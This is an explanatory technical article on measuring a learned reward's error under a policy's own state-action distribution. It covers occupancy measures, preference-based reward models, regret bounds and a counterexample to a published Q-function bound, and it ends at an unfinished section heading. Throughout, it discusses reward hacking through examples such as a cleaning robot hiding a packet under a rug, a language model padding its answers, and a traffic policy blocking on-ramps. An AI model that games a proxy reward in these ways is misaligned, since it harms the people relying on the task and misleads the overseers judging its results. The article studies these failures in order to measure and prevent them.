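# Measuring the error of a learned reward under the policy's own state-action distribution

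## Learned rewards, occupancy measures and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, but most tasks people want machines to do have no such rules. A common remedy is to collect human judgements of the agent's behaviour, fit a model to them, and use the model's output as the reward. This learned reward can agree closely with people on the behaviour they judged but be badly wrong on the behaviour that training later produces, so its average error depends on which situations are included in the average.

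### States, actions and return

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a household robot might have to deal with a crisp packet on the floor. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the packet being on the floor, in the gripper or in the bin. An action, a, is what the robot does next. Transition probabilities give the chance of each following state (the gripper may slip), and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s,a) scores each state-action pair. A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) that the robot picks action a in state s.

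The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, fixes how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps off counts about 35%. The return of a policy is the discounted total that it collects on average. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply that total by (1 − γ), which puts the return on the same scale as the reward for a single step:

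J(π, r) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A reward of 1 at every step forever then gives a return of 1, instead of the 10 that the unnormalized discounted sum would give at γ = 0.9.

### The occupancy measure

The return looks like a statement about time, but one can take time out of it. For each state-action pair, add up the probabilities that the policy is there at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on, discount them, and normalise:

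d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the occupancy measure of π. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the discounted share of visits, and explains that the factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one instead of 1/(1 − γ). Equivalently, suppose the robot is switched off at random, with probability 1 − γ at every step. Then d^π(s,a) is the probability that the robot is in state s, taking action a, when it is switched off.

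Swapping the order of the sum and the expectation, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does in its derivation, turns the return into a plain weighted average:

J(π, r) = Σ d^π(s,a) · r(s,a), summed over all pairs

The reward function supplies the scores and the policy supplies the weights. (Usage varies a little. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the word "measure" for the version without the factor 1 − γ and calls the normalised one a distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues call the normalised one the occupancy measure.)

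The robot now has two possible policies, with γ = 0.9 and a gripper that never slips. Under the first, it lifts the packet, carries it to the bin, and waits from the third step on. Under the second, it pushes the packet under the rug and waits from the second step on. The first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and all later steps together 0.81. The true reward is 1 for every step at which the packet is in the bin.

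| State | Action | Occupancy, bin policy | Occupancy, rug policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet on floor | Lift | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Packet in gripper | Carry to bin | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Packet in bin | Wait | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Packet on floor | Push under rug | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Packet under rug | Wait | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The bin policy has a return of 0.81 and the rug policy a return of 0, but the size of the change in the weights matters more for what follows. The policies choose differently in only one state, yet they have no state-action pair in common. Smaller changes to the policy move the weights less. For example, a robot that uses the rug one time in five spends 0.18 of its discounted time waiting beside a hidden packet.

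The occupancy of a state-action pair is the occupancy of the state times the probability of the action in it, d^π(s,a) = d^π(s) · π(a|s), so a new policy can shift it through either factor. The shift in states is easier to overlook. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate it with a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the policy administers insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than a sensible reference policy makes almost the same individual decisions. But the small shortfalls accumulate, and the simulated patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range, in states that the reference policy rarely reached.

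### When the agent gives a single answer

Chatbots are a simpler case, at least as most training methods treat them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. One prompt arrives, the model answers once, the reward model scores the answer, and the next prompt has nothing to do with the last. The technical name is a contextual bandit. It amounts to setting γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and the occupancy measure shrinks to

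d^π(x,y) = ρ(x) · π(y|x)

where ρ is the distribution of prompts. The policy has no influence on ρ. Suppose that half of all prompts ask for recipes, and that training raises the share of long answers to them from 30% to 90%. The pair "recipe prompt, long answer" goes from 0.15 of the total to 0.45, while recipe prompts remain at one half. Only the distribution of answers can shift.

Much can still go wrong under this simplification, since the space of possible answers is enormous. But it rules out failures like the insulin one, where small changes in action carry the agent step by step into unfamiliar states. Laidlaw and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the simplification would likely stop holding once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, because the model's own output then affects what it has to respond to next.

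### Learning a reward from comparisons

The true reward in the robot example was easy to write down. When a reward is hard to write down, people generally find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score them consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. Pairs they couldn't compare were left out of the data.

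To get from such choices to a reward function one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write R₁ and R₂ for the learned reward r̂ summed over each clip. The model says

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. Fitting means adjusting r̂ until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible; each pair adds a loss of −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected). With a gap of 3 in the right direction the loss is about 0.05. With the same gap in the wrong direction it is about 3.

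Reward models for language models are trained in nearly the same way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, describes the common design. A small layer is added to a language model to turn its final internal state into one number, and the model is trained on prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was so at its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The user preferred the second answer.

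The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted choice the same. It also doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because occupancies sum to one and every return therefore rises by 5. For chatbots, the offset can vary from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair share the prompt and the policy cannot change the mix of prompts. However, the error r̂ − r has no definite size until someone has aligned the two scales.

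The pairs come from some policy's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues began with clips of an untrained policy, which acts roughly at random, and added clips from the current policy during training, at a decreasing rate. They also favoured pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. For chatbots, the answers typically come from a model already trained to imitate human-written demonstrations or, as in PRISM, from a mixture of models. The training distribution D is thus roughly the occupancy measure of an earlier policy or mixture of policies, skewed by the choice of which pairs to show. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the learned reward had to extrapolate to the rest.

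### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers routinely check a learned reward by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of the labelled pairs, fit r̂ on the rest, and count how often r̂ gives the higher score to the answer or clip that the person chose. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each of their reward models, and used the loss on it to control overfitting. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. About half of those random answers would be wrong, so even the true reward would score at most about 95% against human labels.

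Held-out accuracy measures whether the learned reward ranks each pair correctly, so a reward can score perfectly even when the differences between its values are far off. It also measures agreement with the labels, which is the same as agreement with the true reward only if the labels are good. And because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, high accuracy on its own is evidence only about D.

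### Reward hacking and its two causes

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an agent discovering an effective way to obtain reward that its designers did not intend. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it informally as optimising the return J(π, r̂) and ending up with a low J(π, r), and they also give a formal version that uses the correlation between the two rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) repeats a stock example very similar to the crisp packet, in which a cleaning robot hides the trash because it is rewarded for visible cleanliness.

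Two different faults can lie behind this, and they call for different repairs.

A learned reward can be wrong on its own training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a language model that learns to write long explanations because the reward model associates verbosity with quality. In the South African pair, the preferred answer is correct but also longer and more cautious, so a reward for length would fit the pair as well as a reward for accuracy. If labellers pick the longer answer even when it is no better, r̂ will reward padding and be wrong about the answers they labelled. Held-out accuracy won't reveal this error because the held-out labels have the same bias, but more careful labelling would help.

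The other fault is a reward that is correct on its training data but wrong in states the optimised policy reaches. Suppose that people label only clips of the bin policy, and that the learned r̂ is 1 whenever no packet appears in the camera image. On every pair in those clips r̂ equals the true reward, so held-out accuracy is as high as possible. Under r̂ the bin policy earns 0.81 and the rug policy 0.90, because the rug is a step quicker. Optimising r̂ therefore leads to the rug policy, whose true return is zero. More clips of the bin policy would not help, however many were added, because none would show a packet under a rug. The robot ends up at the one state where r̂ is wrong because optimisation searches for high values of r̂, and some of those are overestimates.

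Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical volleys. They attributed this to the occupancy distribution shifting during training, so that the early data captured only part of the true reward. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. A policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic flows freely on the motorway while cars on the ramps stay stuck. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns of the same drift in language models, whose answers differ more and more during training from those the reward model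 learned on, making its scores less reliable and easier to exploit.

Real cases won't always sort neatly. Verbosity could belong under either heading, since long answers in the training data may really have been better, with the link breaking only once a policy started to pad. (*AI Finds A Way* divides the field differently, into flawed rewards and environments with bugs or missing constraints, a division by what needs fixing.)

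### Which distribution?

For the rug policy, the size of the error in r̂ depends entirely on how state-action pairs are weighted. The average of |r̂ − r| is 0 under the training distribution and 0.9 under the policy's own occupancy measure. The maximum over all pairs is 1. Some work on robust decision-making assumes a limit on this maximum error, but Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

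Singha's single-author preprint shows how easy it is to switch between error on any state-action pair and error on the pairs a policy visits. It first defines reward hacking as the existence of some pair that r̂ greatly overrates. That definition is too loose, because an overrated pair that no policy can reach does no harm. A few lines later, it measures misalignment as the average of |r̂ − r| under the policy's own state-action distribution, which gives unreachable pairs no weight.

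The error of a learned reward r̂ is awkward to measure under the policy's own state-action distribution d^π, though this seems the natural choice. d^π is unknown until the policy exists, the policy itself depends on r̂, and human labels may be missing for the state-action pairs it visits.

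## Why the policy's own distribution gives the error in its return

Running a policy π and scoring its behavior with a learned reward r̂ gives J(π, r̂), but the quantity of interest is J(π, r), the return under the true reward. The difference between the two returns has an exact expression, and the only distribution in it is d^π, the policy's own state-action distribution.

### The identity

Both returns are averages over state-action pairs, with the same weights:

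J(π, r̂) = Σ d^π(s,a) · r̂(s,a)

J(π, r) = Σ d^π(s,a) · r(s,a)

The weights agree because d^π depends only on how the policy acts and how the environment responds. Training on r̂ shaped the policy, but once training stops, scoring the same behaviour with a different reward doesn't alter the behaviour. Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms pair by pair gives

J(π, r̂) − J(π, r) = Σ d^π(s,a) · [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)] = E_{d^π}[r̂ − r]

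For the rug policy, the two returns differ by 0.90. This is the share of discounted time the policy spends beside the hidden packet, multiplied by the learned reward's overestimate of 1 there.

Only d^π gives the return error exactly for every possible r̂. Suppose that some weights w(s,a) also did. They would have to work for a learned reward that is right everywhere except at one state-action pair, where it is too high by 1. The return error in that case is d^π at that pair, and the weighted sum of errors is w at that pair, so the two are equal. The same argument applies to every pair, so w is identical to d^π. Another distribution can still give the right answer for a particular r̂. For example, any distribution does if r̂ is too high by the same amount everywhere.

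The identity also applies to changes in return during training. If the learned return rises by 0.2 between two checkpoints, the true return may have risen by 0.2, or it may have fallen by 0.1 while the average overestimate grew by 0.3.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in E_{d^π}[r̂ − r]. Taking absolute values removes the cancellation and gives a bound:

|J(π, r̂) − J(π, r)| ≤ E_{d^π}[ |r̂ − r| ]

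The right-hand side, the on-policy error, equals the return error when r̂'s errors all have the same sign on the state-action pairs the policy visits. Otherwise it is larger. For example, a learned reward that is 0.5 too high for half of the policy's discounted time and 0.5 too low for the other half has an on-policy error of 0.5 and a return error of 0. Heavy optimisation favours overestimates, so one should probably not rely on errors cancelling like this afterwards.

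### The factor 1/(1 − γ), and errors in a simulator

For the unnormalised discounted sum that many papers use, the error is

E_{d^π}[r̂ − r] / (1 − γ)

An average error of 0.01 per step changes the discounted sum of rewards by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 1 at γ = 0.99. The relative error is the same in both cases because the sum also grows tenfold. For a chatbot that answers once, γ is 0, so the error in the return equals the average error in the reward.

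Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in the preprint *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give a more general version in this unnormalised form. They consider a developer who evaluates a policy in a learned simulator that may get both the rewards and the next states wrong. To the reward error at each pair, they add γ times the difference that the wrong prediction makes to the expected value of the next state. The average of this sum under the policy's occupancy measure in the real environment, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly the error in the return. If the transitions are correct, the second term is zero and only the reward error remains.

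### Units and offsets

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) defines the same gap for language models as the average learned score of a model's answers minus their average true score. A harmless offset in r̂ would change the gap, so Wahi restricts it to rewards on a declared common scale and suggests reporting how much the gap has grown since the base model. Offsets cancel in that difference, provided both models face the same mix of prompts.

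### One label in a thousand

A small example shows how much the two averages can differ. There is one state, and the agent acts once, choosing A, B or C.

| Action | True reward r | Learned reward r̂ | Training distribution D | Policy that maximises r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The average of |r̂ − r| under D is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which a developer would hardly notice. A held-out set of 1,000 labelled actions has a 37% chance of containing no example of C. The learned reward correctly ranks 99.6% of held-out comparisons between two different actions. But the policy that maximises r̂ picks C every time, so its on-policy error is 1, its learned return is 1 and its true return is 0. Choosing actions in the proportions of the training data would have earned 0.539.

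The damage grows steadily along the way. A policy that picks A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time has a learned return of 0.59 and a true return of 0.49. Its learned return is about 0.05 higher than under the training proportions, and its true return is about 0.05 lower. The learned return exceeds the true return by 0.10, which equals the share of C, as the identity implies.

This also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking. They call r̂ a proxy for r if the two correlate over the pairs that a base policy visits, and hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. With D as the base policy, the correlation between r̂ and r is about 0.81.

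One could guard against C by requiring a limit on the error at every pair, visited or not. An appendix to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering rewards from demonstrations, does this for tasks of H steps. It proves that when one policy replaces another, the gain in true return is at least the gain in learned return minus 2H times the largest error anywhere. If r̂ is never off by more than 0.001, the true gain in a task of 100 steps is at most 0.2 below the learned gain, out of a possible total return of 100. In the A/B/C example, though, the largest error is 1 and H is 1, so the guarantee subtracts 2 from a learned gain of 0.46. The result is correct but useless, because it allows the true return to fall by 1.54 when it can't fall by more than 0.6 in any case. An intermediate line of the same proof contains a sharper quantity, the difference between the two policies' average errors,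 each under its own occupancy measure. The proof only brings in the largest error after that line.

### A bound on value functions that does not hold

The return describes a policy from its starting point, but many algorithms work with the Q-function, Q(s,a), the discounted sum of rewards the policy can expect after taking action a in state s. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to the Q-function in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that people should label the policy's recent behaviour instead of whatever would most improve the reward model overall. They test the idea on simulated robots and give a bound in support in an appendix.

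Let ε be the on-policy error. Write Q_r and Q_r̂ for the policy's Q-functions under the two rewards, and Q̂ for the approximation to Q_r̂ that the algorithm fits, which is off by α on average under d^π. The claim is

E_{d^π}[ |Q_r − Q̂| ] ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

The proof first separates out the fitting error α. The remaining difference between Q_r and Q_r̂ at a state-action pair is at most the reward error there plus γ times the expected difference at the next pair. The reward error averages ε. For the expected difference, Hu and colleagues treat the next pair as if it also followed d^π, so the same inequality applies again. Repeating this gives ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which sums to ε/(1 − γ).

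The step works if the distribution stays the same when the policy takes one more action, in other words if it is stationary. Hu and colleagues call d^π a visitation distribution and don't specify whether they mean a stationary or a discounted one. For the discounted one the step generally fails. *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the discounted state distribution in matrix form as d = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ρ₀, where ρ₀ is the starting distribution and P moves the policy on by one step. Multiplying out,

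d = (1 − γ)ρ₀ + γPd

If Pd equaled d, this would reduce to d = ρ₀. The policy would then have to start in its long-run distribution of states, and few tasks begin that way.

A chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a numerical example of the failure. The agent starts at state 0 and moves to the next state at every step, with no choices to make, and γ = 0.9. The learned reward is exact except at state 19, where it is too high by 1. In this example, the algorithm also fits its Q-function perfectly, so α = 0.

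- State 19 has occupancy 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0135, so ε ≈ 0.0135 and the claimed limit is ten times that, about 0.135.
- At state t, for t up to 19, the Q-function is off by 0.9^(19−t), because the faulty reward lies 19 − t steps ahead.
- State t has occupancy 0.1 × 0.9^t. Its contribution to the average is therefore 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, whatever t is.
- Twenty states contribute, from 0 to 19, and the average Q-error is about 0.270.

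The true ratio to ε is 20, above the claimed maximum of 10. Moving the faulty state to a later step can make the ratio arbitrarily large, because an error at step n lies in the future of n + 1 visited pairs, including the pair where it occurs. Therefore, no constant that depends only on γ can repair the inequality. If no single reward error exceeds some B, the weaker bound ε · [1/(1 − γ) + log(B/ε)/log(1/γ)] holds. For γ = 0.9, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.54, compared with the originally claimed 0.10.

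Talvitie had already handled this correctly in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018). His bound starts from any distribution over state-action pairs and adds up the reward errors one step later, two steps later and so on, each under the distribution the policy has reached by then. A further term, for errors in predicted transitions, is zero in the chain because the transitions there are exact. With d^π as the starting distribution, the sum is 20ε.

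The inequality holds if d^π is read as a stationary distribution, but ε then measures something different. Suppose the chain ends in state 20, which the agent never leaves. The stationary distribution puts all its weight on that state, so both sides of the inequality are 0, even though the return from the start is still wrong.

The bound on the return doesn't have this problem. In the return from the starting state, each reward error counts once, discounted by the step at which it occurs. In the chain, the unnormalised return is off by 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135, which is exactly ε/(1 − γ). A developer who estimates the return from the fitted function Q̂ must also allow for its fitting error on the starting state-action pairs. These pairs may make up only a share 1 − γ of d^π, so an average fitting error of α under d^π guarantees only an average error of at most α/(1 − γ) on the starting pairs.

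This probably matters little for the advice to label recent behaviour, because Hu and colleagues present the bound as an interpretation of their method and base their case on their experiments. However, an algorithm that relies on accurate Q-values late in long episodes has less of a guarantee than the appendix suggests.

### Estimating on-policy error

The identity is useful in practice because d^π is easy to sample from once the policy exists. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, run the policy from the start, stop it with probability 1 − γ at each step, and keep the state-action pair at which it stops. The same random stopping defines the occupancy measure, so this pair is an exact draw from d^π. Each draw takes a full run, which visits 10 pairs on average at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

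Discounted visitation gives later visits less weight, so picking steps at random from a log of complete runs would over-represent late steps. The difference can be large, although *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes discounted visitation as a slightly warped version of actual visit counts. If episodes last 1,000 steps and r̂ is wrong from step 50 onwards, the faulty steps make up 95% of the log but have 0.5% of the discounted weight at γ = 0.9 and about 60% at γ = 0.99.

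Each draw then needs a true label. In a simulator with a written reward function this costs nothing, while elsewhere a person has to rate the pair on the same scale as r̂. The average of |r̂ − r| over the draws estimates the on-policy error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives the precision. For errors between 0 and 1 and n independent draws, the 95% half-width is

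√( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

which is 0.068 for 400 labels. Halving it takes 1,600 labels. The signed error r̂ − r ranges from −1 to 1, and the same 400 labels locate its average only to within 0.14. Noise in the ratings affects the two measures differently. If r̂ is perfect but each rating is off by 0.2, upwards or downwards at random, the measured absolute error is 0.2 instead of 0, while the average signed error still tends to 0.

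The labels have to be new. If the developer has already used them to fit r̂, the measured error will probably be too low, and if training continues after they are collected, they describe an earlier policy. Ariq and Ahmad therefore keep their real test episodes out of both model and policy training. They subtract the average measured error from the simulated score, which gives an unbiased estimate of the real score however bad the simulator is. A good simulator helps only by making the errors vary less from episode to episode.

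Their results also show that Hoeffding intervals are cautious in small samples. They compared many policies on two simulated locomotion tasks, using intervals wide enough to cover all the comparisons jointly. The intervals contained the true difference more than 99% of the time. But with eight real tests per comparison, the intervals established which policy was better in only 13.2% of decisions on one task and in none on the other.

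### What preference labels can't supply

All of this assumes that a label gives the value of r at a pair. A preference label gives the outcome of one comparison, which does not determine the level of the reward. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) estimates a policy's return from preferences and old data. To fix the reward's level, it has to assume that there is a reference option whose true reward is zero and that people can choose this option in each comparison.

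Estimating the size of a reward difference also takes many labels. Suppose 400 people judge the same two clips and 73% prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. The Hoeffding interval for the probability runs from 66% to 80%, so the gap could be anything from 0.68 to 1.38. If 95% prefer the first, the gap could be anything above 2. With direct ratings, 400 labels were enough to estimate the whole on-policy error to within 0.07. With comparisons, the same number of labels gives the gap for only one pair of clips, and only if the Bradley-Terry model is right about how choices depend on rewards.

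A third difficulty, specific to strongly optimised policies, is that a preference test can miss the error of r̂ under d^π if both outputs come from the policy. Such a test samples two outputs and checks whether r̂ ranks them as a person does. In the A/B/C example both outputs are C, so r̂ scores them equally, the person has no preference, and the test misses an error of 1. Comparing C with an output from the training data would reveal the error, because people would prefer A or B but r̂ scores C higher. Preference tests of an optimised policy therefore need to include outputs from some other policy.

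When running the policy is slow, costly or risky, even collecting fresh samples may be impractical. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for estimating returns from another policy's data. Using that data reintroduces the mismatch between distributions.

### Earlier work on the learner's own distribution

A model can be accurate where its data was collected but wrong where the policy goes. This concern is older than reward learning from preferences. Ross and Bagnell discussed it in a setting where the cost of each state and action is known and the algorithm has to learn the transitions. In their helicopter example, a model fitted near an expert's flight path predicts well there, but the controller computed from it may steer into regions where the model is inaccurate.

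Ross and Bagnell first analyse the plain approach, which collects data once, fits a model, and computes the best policy for it. The guarantee for this approach contains a factor for how much more often the final policy visits any state-action pair than the data did. Nobody can know this factor in advance, and Ross and Bagnell expect it to be large in practice. Where data are scarce, the model may underestimate the cost, which can lead the policy there. The same kind of error can lead the policy in the A/B/C example to choose C.

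Their remedy is to collect data in repeated batches, half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour, and half from the current policy, by the random-stopping method. After each batch, the algorithm refits the model to all the data so far and computes a new policy. This removes the troublesome factor from the guarantee, although a similar one remains for the policy used as the comparison. The guarantee is then that either the procedure finds a good policy or no model of the chosen kind fits the combined data well. Ross and Bagnell present the method as an extension of DAgger, an earlier algorithm for imitating an expert, and as a formal version of control engineers' existing practice of testing a controller, collecting more data and refitting.

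They tried three exploration distributions on a simulated helicopter. In the hovering tasks, the plain approach performed well with only one of them, while the iterative method did so with all three, given enough rounds. They also ran an older variant that used expert data in the first round and only the policy's own data after that. It improved at first and then plateaued, which they attributed to the lack of further expert data.

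Talvitie extended this line of work to learned rewards. His example is a simple video game called Shooter, in which hitting a target earns 10 points and hitting a bullseye earns 20. A flawed model of the game draws garbled explosions that never occur in the real game. A planner using the model encounters them constantly, but real data cannot show what reward they should have. Even a reward function that is perfect on every real state can therefore lead the planner badly astray. Talvitie's solution is to run the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and to compare the learned reward of the imagined state with the points the game awarded at that step. The error again has to be small in the states the planner visits, including those that exist only in the model.

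The remedy takes more work for human judgements than for transitions. Each time a helicopter moves, its movement shows the correct next position. When a robot waits beside a rug, the recording doesn't show the true reward, so a person has to look under the rug to determine it.

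## What on-policy error leaves out when the aim is a good policy

If the on-policy error is small, a policy's learned return is close to its true return, so a developer can trust the score. But the score may be mediocre. Training may have missed much better behaviour because r̂ scored it too low, and samples from the policy won't show this.

### Regret has two sources

Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest learned return. The regret of π̂ is the true return it gives up, J(π*, r) − J(π̂, r). Adding and subtracting both policies' learned returns splits the regret into three differences:

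regret = [J(π*, r) − J(π*, r̂)] + [J(π*, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)] + [J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r)]

The middle difference is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Dropping it and applying the return identity to the other two gives

regret ≤ E_{d^π*}[r − r̂] + E_{d^π̂}[r̂ − r]

The underestimation term, under d^π*, is the average amount by which r̂ undervalues what the best policy does. The overestimation term, under d^π̂, is the average amount by which r̂ overvalues what the trained policy does. On-policy error limits only the overestimation term. (If training stops short of the maximum of r̂, the shortfall in learned return has to be added to the right-hand side.)

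In the A/B/C example, r̂ scores the best action, B, correctly and overestimates C by 1. The underestimation term is therefore 0, the bound is 1 and the regret is 0.6. The 0.4 gap between the bound and the regret comes from the middle difference, since r̂ scores C 0.4 higher than B.

If the learned reward instead scores C correctly, at 0, but gives B 0.4 rather than its true 0.6, the policy that maximises r̂ always picks A. Since r̂ is exact for A, the on-policy error is zero, and the learned and true returns are both 0.5. B would have earned 0.6, so the regret is 0.1. The bound is 0.2, all of it from the underestimate of B.

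Someone has to label behaviour that the policy avoids, because more labels on the policy's own behaviour would only confirm that A is worth 0.5. Ross and Bagnell's procedure does the equivalent for transitions by drawing half of its data from a fixed exploration distribution.

How much underestimation matters is debatable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider it much less worrying than overestimation when the undervalued behaviour is complex, since training on r̂ is unlikely to find such behaviour anyway. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They make an exception for simple behaviour, because training may find good, simple behaviour early, which leads developers to trust the learned reward, and then move away from that behaviour as optimisation continues.

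### The policy's distribution does not exist before training

The overestimation term contains d^π̂, and π̂ comes from optimising r̂, so developers can't measure the term before training, and their measurement no longer applies once they repair r̂. Suppose 50 actions like C are each worth nothing but scored slightly above 1. A developer trains a policy, finds an on-policy error of about 1, and corrects the score of the action the policy chose. The next policy picks another of the 50. The on-policy error stays at about 1 for 50 rounds and then drops to 0.

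Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found a related problem in a simulated maze where a point mass must go around a wall to reach a goal. They tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. The policies trained alongside the rewards had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had true returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took but failed on the different transitions a new policy took. Measuring reward error only under the original policies would probably have missed this failure.

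The usual check, called the rollout method, is to train a policy on r̂ and see how it behaves. This takes a lot of computation, and it can make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm fails. It can also make a bad reward look good. Suppose a learned reward correctly identifies the best of three destinations but ranks the worst above the middle one. The agent goes to the best destination, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If that destination later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the worst. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, add that running an experimental policy is often not an option in autonomous driving or healthcare.

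A guarantee given before training has to hold for every policy the optimiser might reach. The crudest one uses the largest error over all state-action pairs. Neither term of the regret bound can exceed this error, so the regret is at most twice it. This guarantee also covers underestimation and requires no knowledge of which pairs any policy visits. However, as with the guarantee in *Beyond Imitation*, one badly scored pair is enough to make it useless.

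A tighter version uses the largest on-policy error that any policy could have. In a small, fully known environment, one can calculate it by treating |r̂ − r| as a reward and finding the policy that maximizes it. This ignores state-action pairs that no policy can reach and gives little weight to pairs that can be reached only rarely. In the crisp-packet example with the camera reward, the rug policy has the largest on-policy error, 0.90. Regret is again at most twice this value. But the calculation requires the true reward at pairs that nobody has labelled, which is usually unavailable in practice.

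### Errors that change no decision

The size of the error can mislead even when someone can measure it. A learned reward r̂ that is 5 too high everywhere has an on-policy error of 5 but leads to the same policies as the true reward.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, is a less obvious case. Pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

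to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a run, the potential of each state after the start enters twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ(s₀), for the starting state s₀, is left over. Every policy's normalised return therefore shifts by −(1 − γ) times the average potential of the starting states, which no policy can influence. (A constant offset c is the special case in which Φ equals c/(γ − 1) everywhere.) Designers add shaping deliberately, because it can reward progress long before the agent reaches the goal.

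For the crisp-packet robot, let Φ be 5 when the packet is in the gripper, 10 when it is in the bin and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9 the shaped reward is 4.5 higher than the true one for lifting the packet, 4 higher for carrying it to the bin and 1 lower at every step afterwards. With the bin policy's occupancies as weights,

- the average signed error is 0.10 × 4.5 + 0.09 × 4 − 0.81 × 1 = 0;
- the average absolute error is 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.62.

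The on-policy error is larger than the range of the true reward, yet both returns are 0.81. The signed regret bound avoids this problem because anything that shifts all returns equally enters its two terms with opposite signs and cancels.

The error also depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying r̂ by 10 changes no decision but can make the error very large. Conversely, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, even when both are scaled down until the difference between them is tiny. A small error is therefore reassuring only if it is small relative to how much return there is to gain or lose.

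Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how well an algorithm learns from them. In one of Wulfe and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies trained on the true reward averaged a true return of 9.6, while those trained on a shaped version of it averaged 12.0. How easily an algorithm learns from a reward depends partly on how much the reward varies over the policy's behaviour.

### EPIC and the choice of coverage

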